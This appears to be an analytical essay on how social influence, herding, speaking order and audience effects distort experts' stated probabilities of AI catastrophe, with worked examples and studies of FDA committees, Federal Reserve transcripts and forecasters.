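Your colleague's weight is therefore their share of your combined precision. If you think 1%, your colleague thinks 10%, and you are equally precise, you should move halfway on the log-odds scale, to 3.2%. If your colleague is four times as precise as you, you should move 80% of the way, to 6.4%.

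Now suppose you have nine colleagues who are each as precise as you, and their average answer (in log-odds) is 10%. If all the errors are independent, the nine have 90% of the total precision and you should move to 8.0%. But colleagues who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ, the average of n colleagues is only as precise as m independent people, where

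m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The colleagues' combined weight is then m/(m + 1). With ρ = 0.5, nine colleagues count as 1.8 independent people, and even a thousand would count as slightly less than two.

Deference among the colleagues has a similar effect. Suppose eight of them heard the ninth, Ann, and moved halfway to her number. Ann's error then has a weight of 5/9 in the average, and each of the others' errors has a weight of 1/18. The variance of the average is (5/9)² + 8 × (1/18)² = 1/3 of one person's variance, the same as for the average of three independent estimates.

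| How the nine colleagues reached an average of 10% | Independent people they are worth | Weight they deserve | Your 1% should become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worked alone from different evidence | 9 | 90% | 8.0% |
| Eight moved halfway to Ann's number | 3 | 75% | 5.7% |
| They share sources, with error correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% | 4.5% |
| All nine repeat one person's number | 1 | 50% | 3.2% |

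The table assumes that you do not share the colleagues' sources. If you do, a less reliable colleague's estimate can add nothing to yours. For a colleague whose typical error is twice yours, the best weight is 20% if your errors are independent, but zero if they have a correlation of 0.5.

These formulas treat every estimate as a noisy reading of the same quantity. But when people hold different pieces of evidence that all point the same way, the right combined answer can be more extreme than anyone's own. A bigger practical problem is that nobody knows the precision of each estimate. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no record of past catastrophes to check their estimates against, and few of them say whose numbers they had already heard. Someone who hears ten experts say 10% therefore cannot tell from the numbers alone which row of the table applies.

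### When silence passes for agreement

People can also defer to a group opinion that most members privately doubt, because each takes the others' silence for agreement. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Suppose a senior researcher tells a meeting of ten people that the risk is 20%. The other nine each privately think it is 2%, but nobody objects, so each sees eight silent colleagues and concludes that they agree with the researcher.

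A member who counts the researcher and eight silent colleagues as nine independent estimates of 20% would give them 90% of the weight and move from 2% to about 16%. If everyone does this, the members end up close to the agreement they had wrongly assumed, even though only one person had a reason for the figure. The same could happen with a low figure if a senior person calls the risk negligible and the worried members keep quiet.

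The nearest evidence from AI companies is an accusation in Jacob Coxon's resignation post. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words in the press to sound reasonable but express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, and his post was meant to raise the alarm. It also describes only a gap between public and private statements, which is not enough to show pluralistic ignorance. If these people voice their fear to one another, they know what their colleagues think. To detect pluralistic ignorance, someone would have to ask each member of the group privately for their own estimate and their guess at the group's median.

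### Pressure towards high and low numbers

People who describe social pressure in discussions of AI risk disagree about its direction. In one online exchange, a critic of estimates above 70% said they were uneasy about pressure in their own circle to accept a well-known argument for high risk outright, when they wanted to give it only some weight. A defender of high estimates replied that such distortions exist but are stronger in the wider world, where AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. Both could be right, since they were talking about different groups.

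Another participant, whose own figure was about 5%, reported taking the estimates of very worried specialists into account but scaling them down, partly out of concern about the social environment they came from. The participant recognized that if listeners routinely discount high numbers, specialists have an incentive to state even higher ones.

Gowers felt pressure towards both low and high estimates. He had avoided thinking about extinction because he worried that a high estimate would oblige him to act on it, a private motive that doesn't depend on a group. He also realised that his arguments against the risk were the sort that provoke "eye rolls" among people who have studied it. Eye rolls carry some information, because they suggest that a good reply exists, but they are also the kind of disapproval through which normative influence works.

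In some circles, people share their numbers as part of socializing. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book arguing that the risk is very high, complains that many people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures "a bit like baseball cards", which makes even a 5% chance of everyone dying sound ordinary. All of this is testimony from people who chose to speak up, so it shows that they felt pressure but not how much the pressure changed anyone's number.

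### The Harvard event

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) tried to measure how far an audience's views moved by polling it anonymously at the start and end of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, was also the speaker, presenting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

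Both polls asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was.

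| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

One further person had heard nothing about the subject before. The pattern fits the precision formula, which implies that people who know little should learn the most from an hour of argument, while experts have probably heard the arguments already. But people without a settled opinion are also the easiest to influence socially. The two experts who moved down are too few to show a downward trend.

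Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after a talk arguing for high risk, and that anonymity reduces this pressure without removing it. Anonymity also doesn't stop people from privately accepting the group's view. The audience heard the arguments, saw a confident speaker and sat among people who had chosen to attend, whose median estimate was already about 50%. A newcomer who treated the room's opinion as evidence would have sincerely given a higher number. The researchers note that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and they interpret this as a sign of genuine belief updating. But people who think a roomful of others agrees with them would probably become more confident too.

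The event had no comparison group, so its results cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the setting. A better test would randomly assign some people to watch a recording alone and others to watch it in a crowd. An experiment by Mallinson and Hatemi comes closer to this design. As Franzen and Mader describe it, 38% of participants changed their opinion on a local political issue after a group discussion, compared with 8% of those who only read information contradicting their view. The experiment had only 58 participants, so this is weak evidence, and the discussion may also have included better arguments than the written information. In the AI Impacts poll, where people read a single argument without an audience, upward moves only slightly outnumbered downward ones. The movement at the Harvard event was more one-sided, but the audience, the question and the amount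 of argument also differed.

### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton described his own deference unusually clearly in 2024. He gave an estimate of more than 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." In the same answer, he gave 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". The higher figure was his independent impression and the lower one his all-things-considered estimate, so the difference didn't come from a change of mind or a change of question.

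Hinton's adjustment looks like ordinary deference. If the people he knows average 5%, his own view is exactly 50% and his adjusted one is 15%, then he gave the others about 59% of the weight. According to the formula above, that is the right weight for about one and a half independent people as precise as Hinton. That is not much for everybody he knows, but it might be reasonable if they have all influenced one another. If he had treated them as nine independent equals, he would have ended up at about 6.6%. He knew that opinions varied widely. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he contrasted his friend Yann LeCun, whom he associated with a figure below 1%, with Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of doom, and called both positions extreme.

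However, Hinton's public figure has since become less informative. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives his 10–20% as the chance of human extinction within three decades. In 2025, TechSpot reported the same range for AI eventually taking control away from humans, which people might survive. In September 2026, Hinton told the BBC that the danger could arrive within ten years or less, though he had once expected it to take 30 to 50. Yet in October, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he still told The Guardian that the chance of extinction in the coming decades was 10 to 20%. He also said he used the number to convey that the risk is real and serious, not to make a prediction. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into.

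Someone who wants Hinton's overall judgement, and has no other experts to consult, should use 10 to 20%, because that figure already allows for the people who disagree with him. When combining his estimate with those of other experts, a listener should use "more than 50%", because using the lower figure would count those other people's opinions twice. The higher figure dates from 2024, and Hinton gave it without an upper limit or a deadline.

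The choice between Hinton's two figures matters most when he is the only expert quoted, because 50% is more than three times 15%. If nine other experts say 5%, the log-odds average of all ten is 6.6% with Hinton at 50% and 5.6% with him at 15%. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only "more than 50 percent" and accurately labels it a personal estimate. But Hinton said he normally keeps that number to himself, and a reader could mistake it for his advice on what to believe.

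## Speaking in turn: how the order of answers changes the result

Hinton reported one figure that left out his colleagues' opinions and another that included them. In most meetings each person gives a single figure, and how much it reflects other people's opinions depends on how many of them have already spoken. The same experts with the same beliefs can therefore produce a different result if they speak in a different order, even when nobody is trying to please anyone.

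Herding is when people's answers are closer together than their own evidence warrants, whatever the cause. Economists have studied an extreme form, the information cascade, in which later speakers rationally ignore their own evidence and repeat earlier answers.

### The cascade model

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, explains the idea with two restaurants, A and B. What everyone already knows slightly favours A, and each diner also has a private tip. The first diner's tip favours A, so that diner goes to A. The second diner's tip favours B, but the first diner's tip cancels it out, so the second diner relies on what everyone already knows and also chooses A. Since the second diner would have chosen A with either tip, the third learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. Everyone ends up at A, even if every tip except the first favours B.

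In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used the same kind of reasoning to explain why groups conform and why they can suddenly stop conforming.

A simple version of the model shows how often a cascade goes wrong. Suppose 25 experts say in turn whether a new AI system is dangerous. At the start, yes and no are equally likely to be right, and each expert has independent private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. If the evidence for yes and no is exactly balanced, experts follow their own private evidence.

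The first expert says what their evidence suggests, so everyone learns what it was. The second expert does the same, because even if their evidence disagrees with the first answer, the two pieces balance and they go with their own. If the first two experts agree, the third repeats their answer whatever their own evidence suggests, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth expert knows that the third answer revealed nothing new, so they repeat it too, as does everyone afterwards. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third expert answers as if they were first.

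Each fresh pair is right with probability 0.7² = 0.49, wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09 and split with probability 0.42. The chance that the sequence eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore:

0.09/(0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5%

Cascades usually start early. One has begun after two speakers in 58% of sequences and after six in 93%. If the 25 experts had instead cast sealed votes, the majority would have been wrong only 1.7% of the time.

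When experts speak in turn, the group is wrong about nine times as often as when they vote alone, but most of the individual experts are right more often. An expert who joins a cascade is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for one who votes alone. Copying therefore makes sense for each expert, even though it keeps their own evidence from the rest of the group.

If 25 experts agree because of a cascade that began with the first two, their agreement contains only two experts' evidence, which gives odds of about 5.4 to 1. Someone who hears all 25 may think the matter is more settled than that. The agreement is also easily broken. If a published finding only as strong as one expert's private evidence points the other way, the next expert with contrary evidence will find the total evidence exactly balanced, and will go by their own evidence instead of following the others.

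### What a probability reveals

The model depends on experts answering only yes or no. After two experts have said yes, the third says yes regardless of their own evidence. If asked for a probability, the third expert would say 93% if their evidence agreed with the others and 70% if it did not. The fourth expert could then tell which evidence the third had, and add their own to that of the other three. If all the speakers give exact probabilities and know how the others reason, the last speaker's answer draws on everyone's evidence.

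In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices. This let them separate people who had stopped using their own evidence from people who merely made the same choice as everyone else.

Listeners can rarely recover all of a speaker's evidence from the p(doom) they state. Speakers round their answers, which hides evidence that should move someone from 10% to 11%. More importantly, listeners don't know how far each speaker has already moved towards the others. Full cascades are unlikely, but the speakers' errors are correlated. If the first speaker is badly wrong, part of that error carries into every later answer.

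### Five experts in two orders

Suppose five experts privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. They answer in turn, and each speaker after the first gives the midpoint, in log-odds, between their own view and the mean of the earlier answers. Nobody has measured whether people do this with p(doom), but *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* found that people combine their own estimate of a quantity with other people's roughly as a weighted geometric mean. For small probabilities, this is almost the same as averaging log-odds.

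| Private view, and sealed answer | Answer when the lowest speaks first | Answer when the highest speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 17.9% |
| 30% | 8.4% | 30% |
| **Log-odds average: 5.2%** | **2.6%** | **11.3%** |

The group's average is more than four times higher in one order than in the other, although nobody's private view has changed. The first speaker's view makes up 49% of the final average and the last speaker's only 10%, when each should make up 20%. The first speaker's share falls slowly as the group grows, and with 20 speakers it would still be 25% instead of 5%.

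Drawing lots for the speaking order would give everyone the same weight on average, but the result of a single meeting could still fall anywhere between 2.6% and 11.3%, depending on the order drawn.

Even if the speakers reasoned better, the average of their answers would still depend on the order. If each speaker gave equal weight to every private view revealed so far, including their own, the last speaker would say 5.2% in either order, which is the right answer for the group. But a journalist who averaged all five spoken answers would get 2.2% with the lowest first and 12.5% with the highest first. Each later answer includes the early views again, so the journalist should quote only the last speaker.

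Anyone who knew the order and the speakers' rule could also work backwards from the stated answers to the private views. An answer of 1.4% given after an answer of 1% must come from a private view of 2%. But a news story that lists five experts' numbers usually includes neither the order nor any indication of how much each expert had heard.

### Experiments with visible answers

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the cascade model in 1997 with groups of six. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light, so a single draw indicated the right urn two thirds of the time. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Participants then took turns privately drawing a ball, putting it back and publicly guessing which urn it came from, and they earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in 87 of the 122 rounds in which the draws made them possible,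 and some led participants to guess the wrong urn.

These participants may not have reasoned as the model assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran their own version of the experiment and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than rational updating did. People who follow this rule lose some accuracy themselves but give later speakers more to learn from, so real groups may settle on the wrong answer less often than the 15.5% in the example.

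People do converge when they give numerical estimates, and this doesn't always help. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. Between rounds, some saw their group's average, some saw everyone's estimates and some saw nothing. According to the abstract, which Bownds (2011) quotes in *Social influence undermines "The Wisdom of Crowds"*, learning about others' estimates made the estimates less diverse without reducing the group's error. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and people became more confident. Anyone who uses the spread of expert opinion to measure uncertainty would also become more confident if the spread narrowed in this way.

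However, the groups in that experiment did not become clearly less accurate. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) questions even the finding that social influence did not help, because earlier research found that showing people statistics or arguments from their group improved their estimates. The students also answered alone before seeing any information about the others' answers, which speakers in a meeting cannot do.

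Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, removed that first independent answer. Their participants chose between two answers in turn, and some could see how often earlier participants had chosen each one. Seeing this made individual answers more accurate but the majority wrong more often, as the cascade model predicts. In a second experiment, larger online groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions. Wrong majorities showed no tendency to correct themselves on difficult questions, and the chance of an AI catastrophe is clearly a difficult question.

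In a 2020 study, Zhi Da and Xing Huang found the same split between individuals and groups on Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings for a real audience. Users who looked at more public information, including other forecasts, put less weight on what they knew themselves. Their own forecasts improved, but the site's consensus got worse. These users might have differed in other ways, so Da and Huang arranged with the site to hide other people's forecasts for randomly selected stocks and users. The consensus was more accurate when users forecast blind, and in November 2015 the site switched to blind forecasting.

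Earnings forecasters learn within weeks how wrong they were, which gives them some chance to notice that they are copying others too much, but people who forecast an AI catastrophe never get that feedback.

### When seeing other answers helps

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more encouraging result. They randomly assigned people to online groups of 40, which estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal. Everyone answered alone first, then had two chances to revise. In decentralised groups, each person saw the answers of the same number of neighbours. In centralised groups, everyone else saw one person's answers. A control group saw no one else's answers.

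Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* summarises the result: the decentralised groups became more accurate, while centralised influence undermined accuracy. The decentralised groups improved because people with better first estimates tended to revise them less than others did, so the group moved towards its more accurate members.

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) attributes the contradictory findings in this field to the assumption that influence must be either always helpful or always harmful. Much of the contrast between Becker and colleagues' decentralised groups and a round of spoken answers arises because their participants recorded their own estimates before seeing any others, and nobody had more listeners than anyone else. In a meeting, the first speaker influences everyone else without having heard any other answers,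 much like the person at the centre of a centralised group.

The improvement also depended on accurate people changing their estimates less than others did. That is plausible for calories, since someone who cooks a lot has good reason to be confident, but much less clear for AI risk. Some people have stayed at 0.1% for years and others at 99%, and they cannot both be accurate, so a group that drifts towards its most stubborn members might drift in either direction.

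The distribution of first estimates also affects whether centralised influence makes a group more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. When a few first estimates were far higher than the rest, groups with more centralised influence had smaller errors. When the estimates were spread more evenly, decentralised groups did better. A few extreme answers can distort a simple average, and an influential person picked at random is unlikely to have given one of them.

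Experts' p(doom) estimates are very uneven when expressed as percentages. The plain average of the five experts above is 9.6%, and the expert at 30% contributes more than 60% of it. Averaging log-odds removes most of this problem without giving anyone extra influence, so the unevenness is a weak reason to let one respected expert lead the discussion.

### Votes on new drugs

The best evidence from working experts comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines. Their members used to vote aloud in seat order. When a committee considered the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the doctor the chair called on first said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one". In August 2007 the committees switched to simultaneous voting. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) cites Banerjee's model and warns that "momentum" might influence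 later voters, perhaps subconsciously. After the switch, members no longer heard one another's votes before casting their own, but the committees still read out each member's name and vote publicly afterwards.

Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, compared 10,466 votes from before and after the switch. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted together. Experts can agree because the evidence is clear, so Newham and Midjord used a statistical model to estimate how much of the agreement was herding. They estimated that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, which the member would have cast the other way without hearing the earlier ones.

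That small share has a large effect on how united a committee looks. In simulations where yes and no started equally likely, herding raised the proportion of unanimous results from 9% to 25%. Temporary members were more likely than regular members to use earlier votes (55% against 38%), which suggests that newcomers to a subject may be more easily swayed. Voting in turn did the most harm when members had imprecise information, as everyone does about AI catastrophe.

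A later study of the same change, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, gives herding a smaller role. It used transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and measured the breadth of discussion by how much the members' words differed in meaning. After the switch, discussions were broader, members spoke for more equal lengths of time and they put more of their questions to one another. These changes accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect of the voting procedure was no longer statistically significant. The explanation is that members who expect to hear other votes before their own can stay passive during the discussion, whereas members who all vote at the same time must find out beforehand what the others know.

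The recommendations seem to have improved too. Under the old procedure, 6 of the 70 drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. These numbers are small, and all the committees switched on the same date, so there is no unchanged group for comparison. The study still raises a problem for Newham and Midjord's estimate, which relies on the simultaneous votes to show how members vote when they cannot herd. If the discussions changed as well, some of what looks like herding may come from narrower discussions before the vote.

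Hiding the votes also doesn't change the order in which people speak. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split panel votes on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later were more often in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously. This pattern can still reflect herding, because early speakers who win followers end up in the majority, while late speakers have little time to persuade anyone. The study excluded unanimous votes, so it could not detect panels in which everyone had followed the first speaker.

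The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around the year 200, has judges in property cases speak from the most senior down, but in capital cases the most junior judges begin. The traditional reason is that juniors should not have to contradict a senior judge. If people defer only to those above them, starting with the juniors works as well as sealed votes, because nobody hears a superior before answering. But if people also learn from their juniors, the least experienced judge gains too much influence. Under the rule in the five-expert example, the first of the 23 judges in a capital court would have 23% of the weight instead of an equal share of about 4%.

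### The Senate forum of December 2023

On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, held a closed forum on the long-term risks of AI. He began by asking all the participants for their p(doom), according to people in the room cited in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). One unnamed participant called it "kind of surreal" and said that answers varied widely or that people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but would not give his own number. His written opening statement does not include the question. The evidence is therefore limited to a few anonymous accounts and Schumer's partial confirmation, with no published figures or speaking order.

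The participants had reason to disagree. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon alongside Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. If their answers really did vary widely, there was no full cascade, but the order may still have shifted them. In the five-expert example where the expert with the lowest estimate speaks first, the spoken answers run from 1% to 8.4%. That would sound like wide disagreement to anyone in the room, yet the average of those answers is half what it should be.

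The refusals make the answers harder to interpret. Someone with an unusually high or low number may decline to answer after hearing several moderate ones, which would make the stated answers more alike than the participants' beliefs. Schumer also told reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. They may always have held those views or may have softened their views after hearing others, and only sealed estimates collected before the forum could have shown which.

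At his first AI forum, in September 2023, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every person raised their hand, as he recounts in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. The question was broad enough that someone who wanted a light reporting rule and someone who wanted a ban on larger models could both sincerely have raised their hands. People may have waited to see other hands go up, but the unanimity can be explained without herding.

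### Shared news or herding?

Public statements on AI risk also come one after another, though without a chair or a fixed order. When several experts publish similar figures within days, as in September 2026, they may be copying one another or responding to the same news, and it is often impossible to tell which from the figures alone.

Suppose an expert whose estimate is 2% hears a respected colleague say 10%, moves halfway there in log-odds and now says 4.5%. Another expert at 2% reads a new technical report, decides that it supports 10%, gives it half the weight and also says 4.5%. If all five experts from the example heard the colleague, or all five read the report, their answers would narrow from 1–30% to 3.2–17.9%. The narrower range would reflect new evidence about AI if they had read the report, but only one person's opinion repeated five times if they had heard the colleague.

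News can change experts' estimates without bringing them closer together. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds of catastrophe, the expert at 1% moves to 2% and the expert at 30% moves to 46%. Both estimates rise but the gap between them in log-odds stays the same, which would not happen if the experts were copying a single figure. Seeing this pattern requires each expert's earlier estimate of the same outcome over the same period. A dated earlier figure can also help rule out copying, as with the range Hinton gave the month before Hubinger's post.

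Experts can state similar figures even when nobody has changed their mind. A widely read post that puts the probability at 10% encourages others who already believe something similar to say so, while people who put it at 0.1% may see no reason to respond. Readers then see a cluster around 10% that comes entirely from who chose to speak.

Asking experts who had seen the news but not the posts would give better evidence, as would sealed estimates from the same experts before and after. The problem is hard even with good records. Researchers studying the drug committees had thousands of votes, full transcripts and the date the procedure changed, and they still disagree about how much of the unanimity was herding.

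## Audience effects: being named and heard

An audience effect is a difference between what a person reports privately and what the same person reports when identified and heard. Members of the FDA's drug committees vote simultaneously, which prevents them from copying a colleague's vote, but they can still think about the drug company, the patients and the reporters who will learn how they voted.

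An audience can raise or lower the probability a speaker states, even when the speaker has no idea what anyone else thinks, whereas conformity moves an answer towards the group's. A researcher who writes 5% on an anonymous form might say 2% to a Senate committee, to avoid sounding like a crank, and 15% on a podcast whose listeners expect a warning. An audience effect is a difference between the same person's answers in different settings, so a gap between an anonymous survey and other people's public statements does not demonstrate one.

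### Copying others to look competent

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained why someone who wants to look competent might repeat a colleague's answer even when their own evidence points to a different one. They assumed that good experts tend to notice the same things while poor experts make unrelated mistakes, which makes agreement with a colleague a sign of competence.

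Suppose half of all experts are good. Good experts all read the evidence the same way and are right 70% of the time, while poor experts guess at random. Two experts answer a yes-or-no question, and the audience assumes both answers are sincere and later learns the truth. The table shows the probability the audience then assigns to the second expert being good.

| Second expert's answer | Same as the first expert's | Different from the first expert's |
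|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 47% |
| Wrong | 53% | 20% |

An expert who is wrong along with others looks better than one who is right alone. As John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936, it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". People in an information cascade copy others because it makes them more likely to be right, but people protecting their reputations may do so even when it makes them less likely to be right.

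Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that reputation can distort a forecast even when there is no colleague to copy. Suppose an economist's private information points to growth of 6% and public information points to 2%. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 4%. Listeners who assume the forecast is honest can infer that the private information was 6%. But the economist expects growth of about 4%, so private information of 6% will probably look wrong by two points when the official figure comes out. If the economist says 3% instead, listeners infer private information of 4%, which matches the growth the economist expects.

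Listeners who understand this temptation will stop taking forecasts literally. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasters who care only about their reputation cannot then credibly communicate all they know. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) describes an outcome in which such forecasters convey the direction of their private information but not its strength. Jack Clark and Paul Christiano made statements of this kind in September 2026 when they used the phrases "non-zero chance" and "meaningful risk", though ordinary uncertainty would also explain their wording.

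The distortion is limited because the audience eventually learns the truth. Marinovic and colleagues note that if it never did, forecasters who cared only about reputation would always repeat what everyone already believed. A p(doom) is close to this case, because another year of survival hardly helps anyone tell whether 1% or 10% was the better estimate. The pull towards an accepted figure should therefore be stronger than for forecasts of economic growth. But the accepted figure might be 10% in an AI lab and close to zero in an economics department, so the same motive could keep one person's answer high and another's low.

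### Standing out from the crowd

Some forecasters gain more from being right alone than from being right with everyone else. Suppose 100 forecasters all think there is a 60% chance of high growth and a 40% chance of low growth, and those who guess correctly share a prize. If everyone says "high", a single forecaster who switches to "low" has a 40% chance of winning the whole prize instead of a 60% chance of winning a hundredth of it. Once 60 forecasters say "high" and 40 say "low", nobody gains by switching, and the group appears to disagree even though all 100 believe the same thing.

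Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled forecasters who share all their information and found that the spread of their forecasts matches the true probabilities of the possible outcomes. An earlier version of the paper also showed that the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity should stray furthest from the consensus. In twenty years of American growth forecasts, the size of the deviations varied between industries roughly as the model predicts.

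A contest leads forecasters to give their private information too much weight. Marinovic and colleagues estimated that weight from 1,318 growth forecasts that Business Week published between 1972 and 2004. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, when 0.13 would have made their forecasts most accurate. They seemed to care much more about beating their rivals than about looking reliable. But overconfident forecasters would behave in the same way, and so might forecasters who started from different opinions about the economy.

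Experts can gain attention now for extreme views on AI extinction risk, even though nobody would survive an extinction to credit those who predicted it. A podcast host has more reason to invite a guest who says 99%, or one who calls the idea nonsense, than one who says 4%. A serious but survivable AI accident would also allow the most outspoken people to say they had been right.

Which motive is stronger may depend on a person's career stage. According to studies that Marinovic and colleagues review, financial analysts herd less as they gain experience, and older, established economic forecasters make more extreme and less accurate forecasts. If AI researchers are similar, a junior researcher will stay near the lab's usual figure, while a famous one can more easily give an unusual number. The same review cites evidence that herding is stronger for more uncertain and longer-range forecasts,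 and forecasts of AI catastrophe are both.

*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, studied the listeners as well. Participants who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when the people judging them expected honesty. Among analysts, by contrast, greater uncertainty went with more herding. The setups differ too much for either result to settle how AI experts behave.

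### Named and anonymous economic forecasts

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies each economist only by a code number. Dean Croushore, who worked on the survey, explained in 1993 that anonymity lets people forecast what they really believe, such as growth of 5% when the consensus is much lower. But he added that economists may put in less effort when they cannot take credit or blame.

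Marinovic and colleagues compared this anonymous survey with the named forecasts in Business Week and found that the anonymous forecasts were more spread out. Publishing names would have this effect if it pushes people towards the consensus, but the researchers suspected that forecasters exaggerated more in the anonymous survey. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right because it did not match individual economists across the surveys, so the difference may only reflect who answered each one. Industry experts say that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same number they have already prepared for publication. If so, promising anonymity would not reveal their private view.

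The same could happen with p(doom). An AI researcher who has said "10%" in five interviews will probably write 10% on an anonymous form, partly because working out a new estimate takes effort.

### Having to give reasons

An audience can also improve an answer. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to someone. This expectation did not reliably improve their thinking. It helped most when people learned about it before forming an opinion, did not know the audience's views, and believed the audience was well informed and cared more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about any particular conclusion.

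In an experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989), people gave their opinions on political issues and were told that they would have to defend them to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Among those told before giving their opinions, people who knew the audience's politics shifted their opinions towards it, which saved them the trouble of thinking hard. People who did not know considered more sides of the issue, presumably because any objection might come up. Those told only after they had committed themselves to an opinion mostly looked for ways to defend it.

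Most public statements of p(doom) meet few of these conditions. People who post on social media know roughly what their followers think, and people who testify at a hearing have often stated their position many times before. A mixed panel comes closer if its members know, before they settle on a number, that they will have to explain their reasoning to one another. Even then, more effort may not help. Tetlock and Boettger found that accountable people also paid more attention to irrelevant information, and it is hard to know which information is irrelevant in a subject with hundreds of arguments and no feedback.

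### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The committee that sets American interest rates provides a natural experiment on how being heard affects what people say. For years, the Federal Reserve recorded the committee's meetings to help staff write the minutes, but most members believed that nobody kept a lasting record. Members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, after pressure from Congress, and the committee soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their exact words would stay private with what they said afterwards.

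The transcripts also show that the official votes concealed much of the disagreement. Ellen Meade (2005) counted how often members disagreed with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed. They disagreed about 30% of the time in discussion but voted against the proposal only about 7.5% of the time. Votes for the proposal were not necessarily dishonest, since a member can lose an argument and still think it best for the committee to act together.

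Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members of the Federal Open Market Committee became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after they learned that their words would become public, even though publication would be delayed by five years.

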